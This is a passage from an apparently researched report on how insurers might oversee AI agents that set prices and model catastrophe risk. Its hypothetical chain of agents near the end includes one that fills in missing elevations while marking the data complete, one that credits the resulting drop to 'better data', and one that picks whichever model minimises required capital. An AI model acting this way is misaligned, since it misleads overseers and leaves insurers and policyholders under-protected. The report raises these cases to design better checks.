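But the footnote weakens the case for relying on existing frameworks, since the regulators who wrote the guidance declined to extend it to agents. Their reason resembles the industry's warning in GFIA's *AI supervision of the insurance industry must be ‘balanced and proportionate’* (2025) that overly prescriptive guidance could quickly become obsolete. The agencies promised to ask for views on AI "in the near future", according to the law firm Davis Polk, but in July the request was still only planned, according to CRA's *Model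 Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* that the exclusion has made it harder for regulators and banks to discuss agents in the same terms. Hsu is a former acting head of one of the agencies that issued the guidance. The working draft proposes a standard profile for each agent that would record how independently it works, where it may operate, what it may and may not do, and which controls contain it. The firm would have to test these claims, and a change such as a new language model could void the profile.

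An agent's profile for the 10,000 renewals might include permission to fill in up to 200 elevations and a claim that software stops the run at 201. If the supplier updated the model, the insurer would have to check whether the claim was still true. Such a profile could support existing rules without a new law, but the proposal is too recent to have a track record in finance.

Britain has a different gap, in the protection of consumers who take financial advice from chatbots. In July 2026 its Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms treat customers, published a review by Sheldon Mills, an executive director. Seers (2026), in *Financial Services' AI Dangers Highlighted by Regulator's Review*, reports that more than a quarter of UK consumers trust chatbots such as ChatGPT for financial advice, and that few realise the protections for regulated advice don't apply. Mills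 urged the regulator, which doesn't have to follow his advice, to consider within three to six months whether to extend its rules.

For example, a chatbot might persuade a family living near a river that they don't need flood cover. Even if firms already answer for outcomes, that would do little to help the family, because no insurer gave the advice. Mills also raised the risk of many firms depending on a few AI suppliers, which no single insurer can fix by governing its own agents well.

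### Who pays when an agent gets the price wrong

Supporters of existing rules rely on liability as well as regulators. They expect an insurer that might have to pay for its agent's mistakes to take care without being told. The law on who is liable for an agent's actions is fairly clear. Li explains in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that AI agents are not legal persons anywhere, so the law treats them as tools and attributes their actions to their owners. Suppliers may share liability in some cases. Li describes a lawsuit over hiring software in which a California court let claims proceed against the software company Workday, though hiring is quite different from setting flood premiums.

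The financial cost can fall on different people, and some of them may not notice for years.

| Agent's error | Who pays first | Who is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Flood cover is too cheap | The insurer, after a flood | Possibly nobody until the flood |
| Flood cover is too expensive | The customer | A rival insurer or a regulator |
| The insurer wrongly refuses cover | The customer, who may stay uninsured | The customer |
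| The agent makes a poor investment | The insurer, or a fund's clients | The firm, once prices move |
| Reinsurers receive false property data | The insurer, if a reinsurer pays less | The reinsurer, usually after a claim |

Liability works best when the injured person knows about the injury and can prove its cause. A family that an insurer wrongly refuses to cover at least knows about the refusal, but nobody sues over a flood premium that is too low. The insurer eventually bears the loss from underpricing, but the flood may not come for decades, and by then the manager who approved the AI agent may have collected years of bonuses and retired.

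The insurer may also be unable to pay. In the earlier example it had $60 million of capital, and the false elevations hid that one flood could cost it $87 million. With another $10 million of premiums set aside for claims and no reinsurance, it would be $17 million short. In the United States, state guaranty funds, which other insurers finance, would cover much of the shortfall. Careful insurers would then pay for losses caused by a careless insurer's agent, while the owners of the failed insurer would lose no more than they had invested.

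Reinsurers can apply pressure sooner because they study the property data before agreeing a price. In the United Kingdom, the Insurance Act 2015 gives them a remedy when an insurer innocently or carelessly presents a risk unfairly. If a reinsurer charged $2 million for cover but would have charged $3 million had it known the true elevations, it can pay two thirds of each claim, or $20 million on a $30 million claim. The insurer therefore has a good reason to check the elevations before its reinsurance renewal, since any shortfall would come when it is already paying its own policyholders' claims.

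Even when someone sues or investigates, the evidence may be poor. Li notes that agents leave thin audit trails and can behave differently when given the same task twice. Harsh liability could also make firms less willing to report their mistakes. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reports that in November 2026 officials on President Trump's AI task force recommended easing liability to encourage disclosure. Aviation has long offered some protection to people who report their own errors. An insurer that promptly reported its agent's false elevations might deserve similar protection from regulators' fines, but it should still have to pay its claims.

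### Insuring agents' mistakes

Firms can also buy insurance against what their agents do. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) finds that most of this cover is "silent", meaning existing policies neither clearly include nor exclude losses caused by agents. The insurers who sold those policies therefore carry a risk they never priced. Trout works for a company that insures AI agents, so he would benefit from a larger market, but his co-authors include people from established insurers and universities.

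Insurers have begun to exclude such losses. In January 2026, Verisk introduced standard wording that lets insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Demand for cover may rise as exclusions spread. American Banker cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. This growth is less alarming than it seems, because there can't have been many such lawsuits in 2021.

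Trout and colleagues want insurers to offer explicit cover and to price it using tests of the agent, its safeguards and its exposure to shared failures. Such cover could improve safety as well as pay claims. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to manage the hazards of electricity. An insurer today could charge less for an agent that passed a demanding test. In its *Response to Consultation*, techUK likewise told the FSB that its draft had missed the role of insurance in managing AI risk.

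Shared failures are the hardest part to insure, because more than 80% of the deployments that Trout and colleagues consider depend on three suppliers of language models. They recommend that insurers exclude losses from a supplier's failure for now. A formula in Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, shows why. Suppose that in a normal year each customer's agent causes an average loss of $1,000, and that each year there is a 1% chance of a faulty update that raises the average to $500,000 for everyone. The expected loss per customer is about $6,000. However many customers the insurer signs up, the standard deviation of the average loss never falls below:

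√(0.01 × 0.99) × ($500,000 − $1,000) ≈ $50,000

An insurer of AI agents can spread ordinary losses by adding customers, but this does not protect it against a faulty update that affects many of them at once. It faces much the same problem as an insurer that covers only houses on one flood plain.

This kind of insurance would also do little about underpriced flood cover. Liability policies mainly cover harm to other people, so one might pay out when an AI agent wrongly refuses a customer. But an insurer that charges too little has made a bad business decision and will probably have to bear the loss itself.

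### Reviewing where it saves the most

Xu and colleagues also propose a rule for deciding when a person should step in. They want firms to stop reviewing by default and to intervene only when the benefit covers the cost:

expected loss without review − expected loss with review ≥ extra cost of review

Suppose an ordinary renewal has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $500 mistake, and a reviewer catches half of these mistakes. Review then saves 25 cents on average but costs $15, so the agent should proceed alone. But if filling in the missing elevations has a 10% chance of creating a $2 million shortfall, and a reviewer with an independent map has an 80% chance of spotting the problem, review saves $160,000 on average and would cost only $300 even if it took five hours at $60 an hour.

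This has the person check the one decision that affects a thousand prices, which neither a blanket review of premiums nor a rule about large transactions would do. It also fits the trade associations' request for oversight in proportion to risk, and a firm could adopt it without waiting for a regulator.

The evidence so far comes from simulated customers and coding agents, not from insurance pricing. The researchers score each action on factors such as how hard it is to reverse and how much it could affect, and combine the scores with the customer's assets and insurance terms to estimate a loss. On 1,000 real coding records, using these estimates to trigger controls cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. However, the loss figures came from the researchers' own rules, because insurers don't yet have a history of claims caused by agents. The risk score alone only modestly predicted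 which coding runs would fail. Given one failed and one successful run, it would rank the failed one as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

An insurer would have to adapt the method. Filling in an elevation is easy to reverse until the offers go out, so a score that depends heavily on irreversibility might let it pass without review. The insurer also can't take the expected loss from the flood model, because that model uses the same filled-in elevations. As with limits on accumulation, it would be better to use the homes' insured value and an independent flood map to decide what to review.

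## Can a pricing error be seen in a single decision?

Only some pricing errors are visible in a single decision, so an insurer has to know where an error would show before it decides what to review. A person who approves prices one at a time can catch a mistake only if something in the file reveals it, such as a blank field or a photograph of the wrong roof. Other mistakes leave every file looking normal and show up only when someone compares a thousand files or notices which customers have accepted their quotes. People who prefer to monitor the whole portfolio tend to worry about these mistakes, while those who want a person to approve each decision tend to worry about the kind visible in a single file.

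### Applications with missing facts

Richardson and colleagues at Brigham Young University ran the most relevant experiment on single decisions, which concerns small-business insurance. They used a language model to write a 143-page underwriting guidebook covering 127 types of business, then created five applications for each type, 635 in all. People checked that the facts, the correct decisions and the reasons for them agreed.

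Of the five applications, one followed all the rules, one openly broke a rule, and one required the system to combine facts. For example, an application might say that a shop leases 12,000 square feet and uses half of it to sell groceries, without stating that this makes 6,000 square feet of grocery space, which is over the guidebook's limit of 5,000. The last two applications each lacked a fact that mattered. The system could find the missing fact in outside data for one but not for the other, so the correct decision on the latter was to refer it to a person.

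The researchers ran the applications through the three pipelines described earlier: a single language model, a model that retrieved guidebook passages, and an agentic system. In the agentic system, one agent sorted the applications, one worked out what was missing and looked for it, and one checked multi-step reasoning. The table shows how often each pipeline made the correct decision with GPT-5.2, the stronger of the two models tested.

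| Type of application | Single model | Model with retrieval | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows all the rules | 96.9% | 95.3% | 100.0% |
| Openly breaks a rule | 84.3% | 83.5% | 81.9% |
| Requires combining facts | 70.1% | 66.1% | 78.0% |
| Missing fact, available elsewhere | 80.3% | 85.8% | 88.2% |
| Missing fact, not available | 56.7% | 53.5% | 84.3% |
| All applications | 77.6% | 76.9% | 86.5% |

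The last type of application most resembles the missing elevations. Of the 127 applications whose missing fact could not be found anywhere, the single model accepted or rejected 55 (43%) instead of referring them, the model with retrieval 59 (46%), and the agents 20 (16%). These figures include rejections, so they are upper limits on how often each pipeline wrongly accepted such an application.

The agents' extra steps mattered more than the choice of model. With GPT-4o mini, a much weaker model, the agents still scored 85.1% overall, well above the stronger model on its own. An insurer can therefore make an agent much more likely to stop at a blank field by giving it an explicit step for doing so.

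The results also give some support to reviewing individual decisions. The agents got 23 of the 127 open rule-breaches wrong, slightly more than the single model did, and in each case the breach was written in the application. An underwriter who checked the file against the rule would have a fair chance of noticing the breach.

The experiment is much less informative about homes exposed to floods or wildfires. The systems accepted, rejected or referred each business, but never set a price. Each application was also separate, so a bad repair to one couldn't affect many others. And it was clear which facts were missing, whereas a false elevation can go unnoticed.

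An agent that notices a gap in the evidence also has to request the right thing. *FinRiskAtlas* (Zhong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) replayed 680 moments from past Chinese-language reviews of financial risk and tested whether language models would proceed or request more evidence. The human reviewer had made a request at 583 of those moments. The best model, Ling-2.6-1T, also made a request in 97% of those cases, and 83% of its requests matched what the reviewer needed, so it made the right request about 80% of the time. Qwen3.7-Max made better requests, but it made them in only 58% of the cases.

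Most of the models matched the reviewers' requests more often than they matched the reviewers' decisions to go ahead. The typical gap was 46 percentage points. At an insurer, agents like these would send underwriters many files that didn't need attention, and underwriters who see too many of those may start to skim.

### A thousand quotes that look normal

Because of the false elevations, the agent quotes $1,250 for each of the 10,000 homes in the example, when it should quote $3,750 for each of the 1,000 low-lying ones.

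An underwriter who opens the file of a riverside house sees a typical elevation, a modelled loss of $1,000 and a premium of $1,250. The elevation is false, but the three figures are consistent with one another. Checking the house next door makes the wrong price look more convincing, because that house has the same false elevation and therefore the same figures.

The $2 million a year missing from expected claims would grow as customers responded to the low price. Rivals with the correct elevations would quote about $3,750 for a low-lying home, so an owner who switched to this insurer would save $2,500 a year. The last column of the table shows the effect if the low price doubles the number of low-lying homes the insurer covers.

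| | Correct elevations | False elevations | False elevations, after low-lying homes double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-lying homes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Yearly premiums | $15 million | $12.5 million | $13.75 million |
| True expected claims | $12 million | $12 million | $15 million |
| Expected claims missing from the model | $0 | $2 million | $4 million |

In the last column, expected claims exceed premiums by $1.25 million before the insurer has paid its staff or its investors. But managers would see 1,000 new policies and, in most years, no flood. The new customers would look like some of the insurer's most profitable.

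This could happen quickly even though most people rarely change insurer. In California, homeowners cancel about 8% of home policies a year. At that rate, if rivals insured another 12,500 low-lying homes in the area, their owners would cancel about 1,000 policies a year. The insurer would double its low-lying business in one year if it won all of those homes, or in two years if it won half.

Each of those 1,000 new files would look normal on its own, but together they would look odd, because only a tenth of the insurer's homes used to be on low ground near water and now nearly all of its growth is there. The insurer can see this from addresses alone, without relying on the false elevations. The $330 million cap on insured property in the flood zone, described earlier, would limit the zone to 1,100 homes and the shortfall to $2.2 million, but it would not reduce the original $2 million.

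### Competition selects the underpriced quotes

An insurer can lose money in a similar way without any fault in its data. Suppose five insurers estimate the yearly claims on a home whose true cost is $1,000. Their estimates are right on average, but each has an independent random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $200. The customer buys from the cheapest. The lowest of five such estimates lies on average 1.163 standard deviations below the true cost:

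expected lowest estimate = $1,000 − 1.163 × $200 ≈ $767

The winning insurer has underestimated the cost by about $233. If all five insurers add 25% to their estimates, the winning premium averages about $959, which doesn't cover the claims, even though no insurer's model is biased. The average shortfall in the winning estimate grows with competition, from $113 with two insurers to $308 with ten.

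Economists call this the winner's curse, and actuaries have long known about it. The Winner's Curse GIRO Working Party (2009), a group of British actuaries, subtitled its report on the subject "The Unmodelled Impact of Competition". Super Review, an Australian trade publication, reports a similar warning from Colin Yellowlees, a pricing actuary at Reinsurance Group of America. He said that when insurers compete to cover groups such as a company's employees, the lowest of the insurers' best estimates would be materially below the expected cost of claims.

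A reviewer has almost no chance of spotting this underpricing in a single quote, because about one in eight of any insurer's estimates would be at least $233 too low by chance. Auditing every quote wouldn't help much either, since the errors across all quotes average zero. The underpricing appears only among the quotes that customers accept. To find it, the insurer has to compare accepted quotes with declined ones, using a second estimate of each home's risk that wasn't used to set the original price.

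Evidence from wildfire insurance suggests that the effect is large. *How Are Insurance Markets Adapting to Climate Change?* (Boomhower, Fowlie and colleagues, 2024) used public rate filings to reconstruct what six Californian insurers would have charged for up to 100,000 houses in 2021. State Farm priced wildfire risk separately for each square kilometre, while Allstate used a broader score that put some quite different homes in the same category. In a simulated market where each owner chose the cheaper of these two companies, the homes that Allstate won had expected wildfire losses about 50% higher than homes that looked identical in Allstate's system but went to State Farm.

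This result comes from a simulation based on real prices, and the researchers measured risk with a commercial catastrophe model rather than actual claims. The effect was smaller when they assumed that switching insurers was inconvenient. The prices came from conventional formulas, not AI agents. The result is still relevant to the elevation fault, because when an agent gives a thousand homes the same typical elevation, the insurer becomes the less informed company for those homes. Fowlie described that position to LAist, a Los Angeles news site: "the winner's curse here is the homes I'm winning".

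When rivals may have better information about risk, insurers can protect themselves by charging more than their own estimates suggest. Boomhower and colleagues found prices consistent with this. In the riskier categories, Allstate's wildfire charge was close to the cost of insuring a home riskier than 90% of those in the same category. Allstate also turned away new customers at most addresses with a wildfire score above 30, on a scale from 5 to 100.

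An agent that priced each home at its modelled cost plus a standard margin would remove this protection while making every price look more accurate. An underwriter who didn't know the reason for the extra charge might approve of the change. The insurer therefore has to build the charge into the agent's pricing rules, since reviewers are unlikely to restore it file by file.

### Errors that a homeowner can see

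Other pricing and underwriting errors are obvious to anyone who knows the house. The best-documented ones involve aerial photographs, which insurers use to judge the condition of roofs and gardens. According to the Maine Bureau of Insurance, homeowners have complained that images showed the wrong property, were more than 18 months old, or didn't clearly show any damage. Some didn't learn that their insurer had used an image until shortly before a hearing about the decision not to renew their policy.

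Other states have had similar disputes. PropertyCasualty360 (2024) reports that Connecticut's insurance department sent insurers a notice in March 2024 after complaints about non-renewals, some of them based on unsubstantiated concerns about roofs. In the Pennsylvania Insurance Department's *Shapiro Administration Urges Insurers to Properly Use Aerial Imagery and Verify Damages*, the state's insurance commissioner says that some images used against policyholders "barely identify the structure of the home". The Standard, a San Francisco news outlet, spoke to more than 25 Bay Area homeowners who had received non-renewal notices, and reports that insurers there cited roof damage that did not exist.

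These cases come from live use, but there is no sign that an AI agent made any of the decisions. They don't show how common such errors are, because nobody has published the number of images that insurers judged correctly. They also leave out rotten roofs that look sound in a photograph, because nobody complains about those.

Regulators have mostly responded by trying to let homeowners correct the facts. The Tennessee Department of Commerce and Insurance's *Use of Aerial Imagery by Insurers* (2026) says insurers should use aerial images as only one source of information and let owners dispute them. If an image is unclear, the insurer should find out more, for instance by inspecting the house. Under Tennessee law, it is an unfair practice to deny a claim solely because of an unclear image that doesn't reflect the property's current state, or to fail to give the customer copies of images used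 in the denial. The state's commissioner said in *TDCI Shares Important Considerations for the Use of Aerial Imagery* that he knew of no such non-renewals in Tennessee, so the bulletin is partly a precaution. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reports that many insurance departments now also expect insurers to give specific reasons and allow time for repairs.

Sending the owner the photograph of the roof is sensible and cheap, because the owner knows more about the roof than any underwriter and will check it for free.

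Wildfire scores are harder for an owner to check. California gives homeowners a right to appeal their score, but they can correct only the facts behind it, such as the location of the house. Boomhower and colleagues found that expected losses varied widely among homes with the same score, particularly at the high end. A homeowner could therefore have a correct score and still pay far too much for that house's risk.

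### Similar homes, different answers

An agent may also assess two nearly identical houses differently. Insurers often disagree on price, so a difference between their quotes isn't proof of a mistake. In the Californian data, the six insurers' quotes for the same house had an average standard deviation of $578, and the gap between the cheapest and the most expensive was almost $1,500. But a single insurer should charge similar prices for two similar houses on the same street, and an underwriter who sees only one of them can't tell whether it did.

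The best recent evidence on this kind of inconsistency comes from a general benchmark. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 language models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five most consistent models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. On average, they would get all four variants right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row, 85.8% of the time.

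The benchmark makes models look worse than they would on ordinary work, because it includes only questions that at least one model got wrong. Individual volunteers also made mistakes, answering about 91% of the original questions correctly. The pattern of errors is still useful to an insurer deciding how to check an agent.

Running the agent several times on the same house and looking for disagreement would have caught few of the best model's errors, because when the model misread something, it usually misread it again. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on all four tries for 97.5% of questions and on at least one of the four for 97.9%. It therefore gave a mix of right and wrong answers on only 0.4% of questions, and was wrong every time on 2.1%.

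Comparing similar cases would have worked better. Failing one variant only weakly predicted that a model would fail the others. In between 61% and 85% of the groups with any failure, the 12 most consistent models had trouble with just one variant and answered the other three correctly every time. If an agent made the same kind of error with houses, the mispriced house would stand out from its neighbours. Software could look for such outliers across all 10,000 homes and send them to an underwriter. But it would miss the false elevations, because a thousand neighbouring homes with the same error would not stand out from one another.

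The benchmark results also suggest that an insurer would probably gain more from having underwriters look at roof photographs than from having them check the agent's arithmetic. Mistakes in reading images accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, and extra reasoning did little to prevent them. When the researchers reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its consistency score fell by 42 percentage points on maths and symbolic tasks but only 3 on visual ones. People did best on the visual questions and worst on those involving maths and logic.

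Unfair treatment of a group also can't be seen in a single file. Suppose an insurer declines to renew 20 of 1,000 policies in one neighbourhood and 60 of 1,000 in another, each time because of a stained roof. A reviewer could look at all 80 photographs and find a stain in every one. The difference between the neighbourhoods is far too large to be chance, but someone has to notice it before anyone can investigate whether it reflects older roofs, worse photographs, or an agent that mistakes a common local roofing material for damage.

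Accurate prices can also affect groups differently. *The Efficiency and Equity Impacts of Risk Classification in Catastrophe Insurance* (Boomhower and Fowlie, 2025) found that more detailed wildfire pricing in California shifts costs onto lower-income households, because they tend to live in places with higher wildfire risk. More detailed pricing also encourages owners to protect their homes. Whether that trade-off is acceptable is a political question that a reviewer cannot consider when approving one correct price at a time.

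### Which errors each form of oversight could catch

The table compares approving each decision with three alternatives. In portfolio comparison, a person or software looks for patterns across many homes.

| Error | Approval of each decision | Limits with exceptions | Portfolio comparison | Customer complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the wrong roof | Yes, if the reviewer can match it to the address | Only if every refusal goes to a person | Unlikely | Yes, if the owner sees it |
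| Missing fact that the agent ignored | Yes, while the field is still blank | Yes, with a rule about blanks | Yes, by counting blanks | Only if it hurts the customer |
| One home read differently from its neighbours | Seldom | Only if the price changes a lot | Yes | Only if it hurts the customer |
| A thousand false elevations | Only with an independent map | Yes, with a limit on filled-in values | Yes | No |
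| Underestimates that win customers | No | Partly, with a cap on sales | Yes, with a second estimate of risk | No |
| More refusals in one group | No | No | Yes | Individual refusals only |

Reviewing decisions one at a time is most justified for refusals and cancellations, because the evidence is often in the file, there are far fewer of these decisions than routine renewals, and a mistake can leave a family without cover. It is much harder to justify for routine prices. Even a tireless, careful reviewer would approve the riverside quotes unless the screen showed a map, and software can check every home against a map before the offers go out.

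Some portfolio comparisons can't happen that early. The insurer can't know which customers will accept until they have their quotes, and by then it may be committed for a year. An agent that sells to new customers could therefore release its quotes in batches. If one in ten people normally accepts, 200 quotes near the river should produce about 20 sales. Fifty sales would be a clear warning that the prices were wrong. The insurer could stop issuing quotes at that point, with 50 underpriced homes and an expected shortfall of $100,000 a year.

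## Can an error in a catastrophe model be found before the catastrophe?

Every approach to oversight described so far assumes that an underwriter, a manager, a regulator, a customer's lawyer or someone else will notice an error in time to correct it. An insurer that releases quotes in batches can discover a wrong price within days, because customers react to it. Nobody reacts that quickly to a wrong estimate of tail losses, such as those from a rare flood, so the error may go unnoticed until the flood happens.

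### How little a quiet decade proves

Suppose an insurer's catastrophe model gives a 1% chance each year that flood claims will exceed $40 million, but the true chance is 2%. A decade without a loss that large is likely either way. The chance would be 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, if the model were right, and it is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, at the true risk.

Dividing one probability by the other shows how strongly the quiet years favour the lower risk.

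| Years without the loss | Probability if the risk is 1 in 100 | Probability if the risk is 1 in 50 | Odds in favour of 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 82% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 50 | 61% | 36% | 1.7 to 1 |
| 100 | 37% | 13% | 2.8 to 1 |
| 295 | 5% | 0.3% | 20 to 1 |

An insurer that wanted odds of 20 to 1 before trusting the lower figure would have to wait about 295 years:

years needed = log 20 ÷ log(0.99 ÷ 0.98) ≈ 295

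Even a flood is weak evidence about the true risk. A year with claims above $40 million is twice as likely at a 2% risk as at a 1% risk, so it favours the higher figure by only 2 to 1. If the true risk were 2%, an insurer would need about 765 years of records, on average, counting both floods and quiet years, to favour 2% over 1% by 20 to 1, and the climate and the buildings would change greatly in that time.

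Larger errors show up sooner. If the supposed 1-in-100-year loss were really a 1-in-10-year loss, the chance of a decade without one would be only 35%. But an error of a factor of two is enough to leave an insurer badly short of capital, and the insurer will almost never detect it from experience alone.

### Experts' models already miss and disagree

People made many of these errors before AI agents were involved. *Climate change spells death of certainty*, a Risk.net article, reviews the five largest catastrophes of 2018. The two main modelling firms, AIR Worldwide and RMS, estimated an average of $14.25 billion in losses for the five combined, about 65% below the actual $40.3 billion. The comparison probably exaggerates the usual error, because an event that costs more than expected is more likely to be among the five largest.

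Estimates have also varied widely since then. After the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025, Moody's, which now owns RMS, estimated the insured loss at $20 billion to $30 billion, while CoreLogic estimated it at $35 billion to $45 billion. The reinsurer Swiss Re later put it at about $40 billion, a third more than the top of Moody's range.

Loss estimates made after an event test only part of a catastrophe model. Modellers already know roughly where the storm or fire went, so an inaccurate estimate usually points to faulty property data or damage curves. Even if the estimate is accurate, that is no evidence that the model has the right return period for that event.

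Insurers can also compare models without waiting for a disaster, but few outsiders can. Dusseau et al. (2026) found very few published comparisons, because catastrophe modellers release so little data. In one they cite, two flood models for Los Angeles agreed on which properties were at risk only about one time in four. In a Bloomberg Green analysis, apparently of the same two models, about one property in five received similar scores (Insurance Journal, 2024). Dusseau et al. also cite a comparison in which eight flood models for China differed by up to a factor of four.

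Some of this disagreement arises because companies define risk differently. The climate non-profit CarbonPlan compared scores from two companies, XDI and Jupiter. XDI's score measured potential damage as a share of a property's value, while Jupiter's measured the hazard itself, such as the depth of a 1-in-100-year flood. The results were similar for whole states but differed systematically for individual properties, according to Dusseau et al. An insurer with homes across an entire state may therefore get a reasonable total from either company, but it shouldn't base the premium for one riverside house on a single score.

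The broadest comparison, *A Risk Professional's Guide to Physical Risk Assessments* (2025), covers 13 vendors. GARP, the association of risk managers that published it, reports that some vendors rated certain properties as highly exposed while others did not. Altiorem's summary of the study, *A risk professional's guide to physical risk assessments*, reports that estimates of both water depth and damage varied widely for a 1-in-200-year flood in 2030. Under the same high-emissions scenario, the vendors also assumed different amounts of warming by 2100, from 3.2°C to 5.7°C. This problem is separate from errors in the economic scenarios that investors use.

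A follow-up by the Investor Leadership Network found that vendors disagreed about which hazard threatened an asset most and, in at least one case, about whether it faced any acute risk. Steinberg (2026) points out in *Why Vendors Disagree* that investors, banks and insurers all rely on such data. An AI agent that chooses a vendor may therefore be deciding whether a house is rated as at risk.

### Storms missing from the training data

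AI weather models learn to predict the weather from decades of past data. They aren't AI agents, and most forecast days ahead rather than estimate return periods. But they run thousands of times faster than conventional models, so a catastrophe modeller could use them to simulate far more storms than have been recorded. That would help only if the models could produce storms worse than the ones they learned from.

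In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI models can predict gray swans, extreme events that are physically possible but absent from the record. They trained versions of the AI model FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015, with and without periods that contained tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above. They then tested each version on 20 real Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

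The version trained without strong storms failed badly at forecasting them. The lower the pressure at a cyclone's centre, the stronger the storm, and the researchers counted a storm as Category 5 when its pressure fell below 970 hectopascals. This version's forecasts barely went below 980. When it started from a storm already stronger than any tropical cyclone in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. A version trained with the same amount of data removed at random did fine, so the shortage of data wasn't the cause.

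The most worrying result for an insurer is that the faulty version forecast ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of the strongest cyclones about as well as the other versions. Those forecasts gave no sign of the fault, so an insurer that approved the model on general accuracy would have bought one that failed on the storms that matter most for its capital.

Hassanzadeh repeated the warning in April 2026, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). The same month, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that three AI models underestimated how often weather records were broken and by how much.

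Several newer studies dispute that finding. The three models each produced a single forecast, which tends towards the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow is equally likely to reach 30°C or 40°C, that average is 35°C, which will look five degrees too low whenever the temperature reaches 40°C. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, argue that it is fairer to test what probability a model assigns to the record. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) found that even the single-forecast models were often more informative about extremes than a leading physics-based model, after both received the same statistical treatment.

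Newer AI weather models produce an ensemble, a set of possible forecasts. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, examined heat records over land in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of those records were hotter than every forecast in the leading physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for Google's WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics-based ensemble's figure to between 9% and 16%, though the AI models remained better on other measures.

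Wind, which matters more to hurricane insurers, has been harder for AI to forecast. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that AI's advantage shrank for the most extreme wind records and for longer forecasts. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the insurer AXA and the French institute INRIA, scored forecasts of 41 cyclones from 2025. One AI model located about 90% of them better than the physics-based ensemble did, but it still underestimated their peak winds. One likely reason is that AI models learn mostly from a reconstruction of past weather in which cyclones are too weak.

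Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones addresses the problem of weak winds in AI forecasts by also learning from a database of nearly 5,000 observed storms. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) found in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* that its forecasts of track, strength and size were as accurate as those that leading operational models made a day or more later. Weak winds are evidently an avoidable flaw in AI forecasting.

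These improvements don't contradict the 2025 experiment, because they concern local records, which can be ordinary weather elsewhere. A temperature of 40°C was unprecedented in London in July 2022 but would not be unusual in Seville, so an AI model could have learned about such heat from other places. Similarly, when Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from the training data for only one ocean basin, FourCastNet forecast that basin's Category 5 storms much better than when it had trained on no strong tropical cyclones at all. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* considers the same possibility for Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024.

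None of the newer studies repeated the experiment of withholding strong storms everywhere. Their forecasts also extend at most 15 days and start from the current state of the atmosphere, which may already contain the beginnings of a storm, whereas a catastrophe model has to estimate how often such a storm would form. An insurer should therefore not rely on a good hurricane forecasting model to estimate 1-in-200-year losses until someone has tested it for that purpose.

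### What an agent adds

Someone has to choose a catastrophe model's version and settings, prepare the property data and pass the results to colleagues. Richardson and colleagues sketch how agents could help by updating exposure data, coordinating runs of vendors' models, retrieving reinsurance terms and drafting alerts when losses exceed a threshold. They present this as an illustration rather than a tested system, and warn that relying on it too heavily could lead people to focus on whether the process ran correctly instead of whether the results made sense.

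Choosing among models creates a risk even when every model is credible. Suppose the insurer in the running example has a true 1-in-200-year loss of $87 million, and five versions of a model each estimate it. The estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of 20%. The lowest of the five will average about $67 million. If the agent's instructions reward a low capital requirement, the agent may well choose the version that produced the lowest estimate.

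With an average annual loss of $12 million, the insurer would then appear to need $55 million of capital. It has $60 million, so its solvency ratio would be 109%, when the true ratio is 80%. A reviewer would find a reputable model, a correct calculation and a passing ratio. An analyst under pressure could do the same, but an agent can try dozens of combinations overnight. The insurer should choose its model before seeing the results and record every run, including the ones it didn't use.

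Mistakes can also spread when AI agents pass results along a chain. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) explains that an agent may be excellent at difficult analysis and still misread a simple chart. The next agent typically builds on the wrong figure without the sanity check that a human colleague might make. In the paper's invented example, one agent reads 10,500 units as 105,000, and others then order the materials, reschedule the factory and book the trucks.

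With the missing elevations, the chain might look like this:

1. A data agent can't read the supplier's new file. It fills in 1,000 typical elevations and marks the dataset as complete.
2. A modelling agent runs the flood model and gets a 1-in-200-year loss of $50 million instead of $87 million.
3. A reporting agent attributes the fall to better data.
4. A capital agent cuts the capital requirement from $75 million to $40 million.
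5. A reinsurance agent buys cover for losses up to $50 million, so an $87 million flood would leave $37 million uncovered.

The modelling, capital and reinsurance agents correctly process the figures they receive. The reporting agent makes the problem worse because its explanation gives people a reason not to investigate.

Reid and colleagues explain how errors can spread, but their account is conceptual and doesn't cover how often they do. An insurer could measure that by planting a false value in the first agent's output and recording how far it travels before something stops it.

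A warning can also be lost in the handovers between agents. Suppose the data agent does report that it estimated 1,000 elevations, and each of the four handovers has a 90% chance of preserving that note. The note then has only a 66% chance of reaching the reinsurance agent. Storing the warning with the elevations, so that software carries it into every later calculation, would be much safer than relying on each agent to repeat it.

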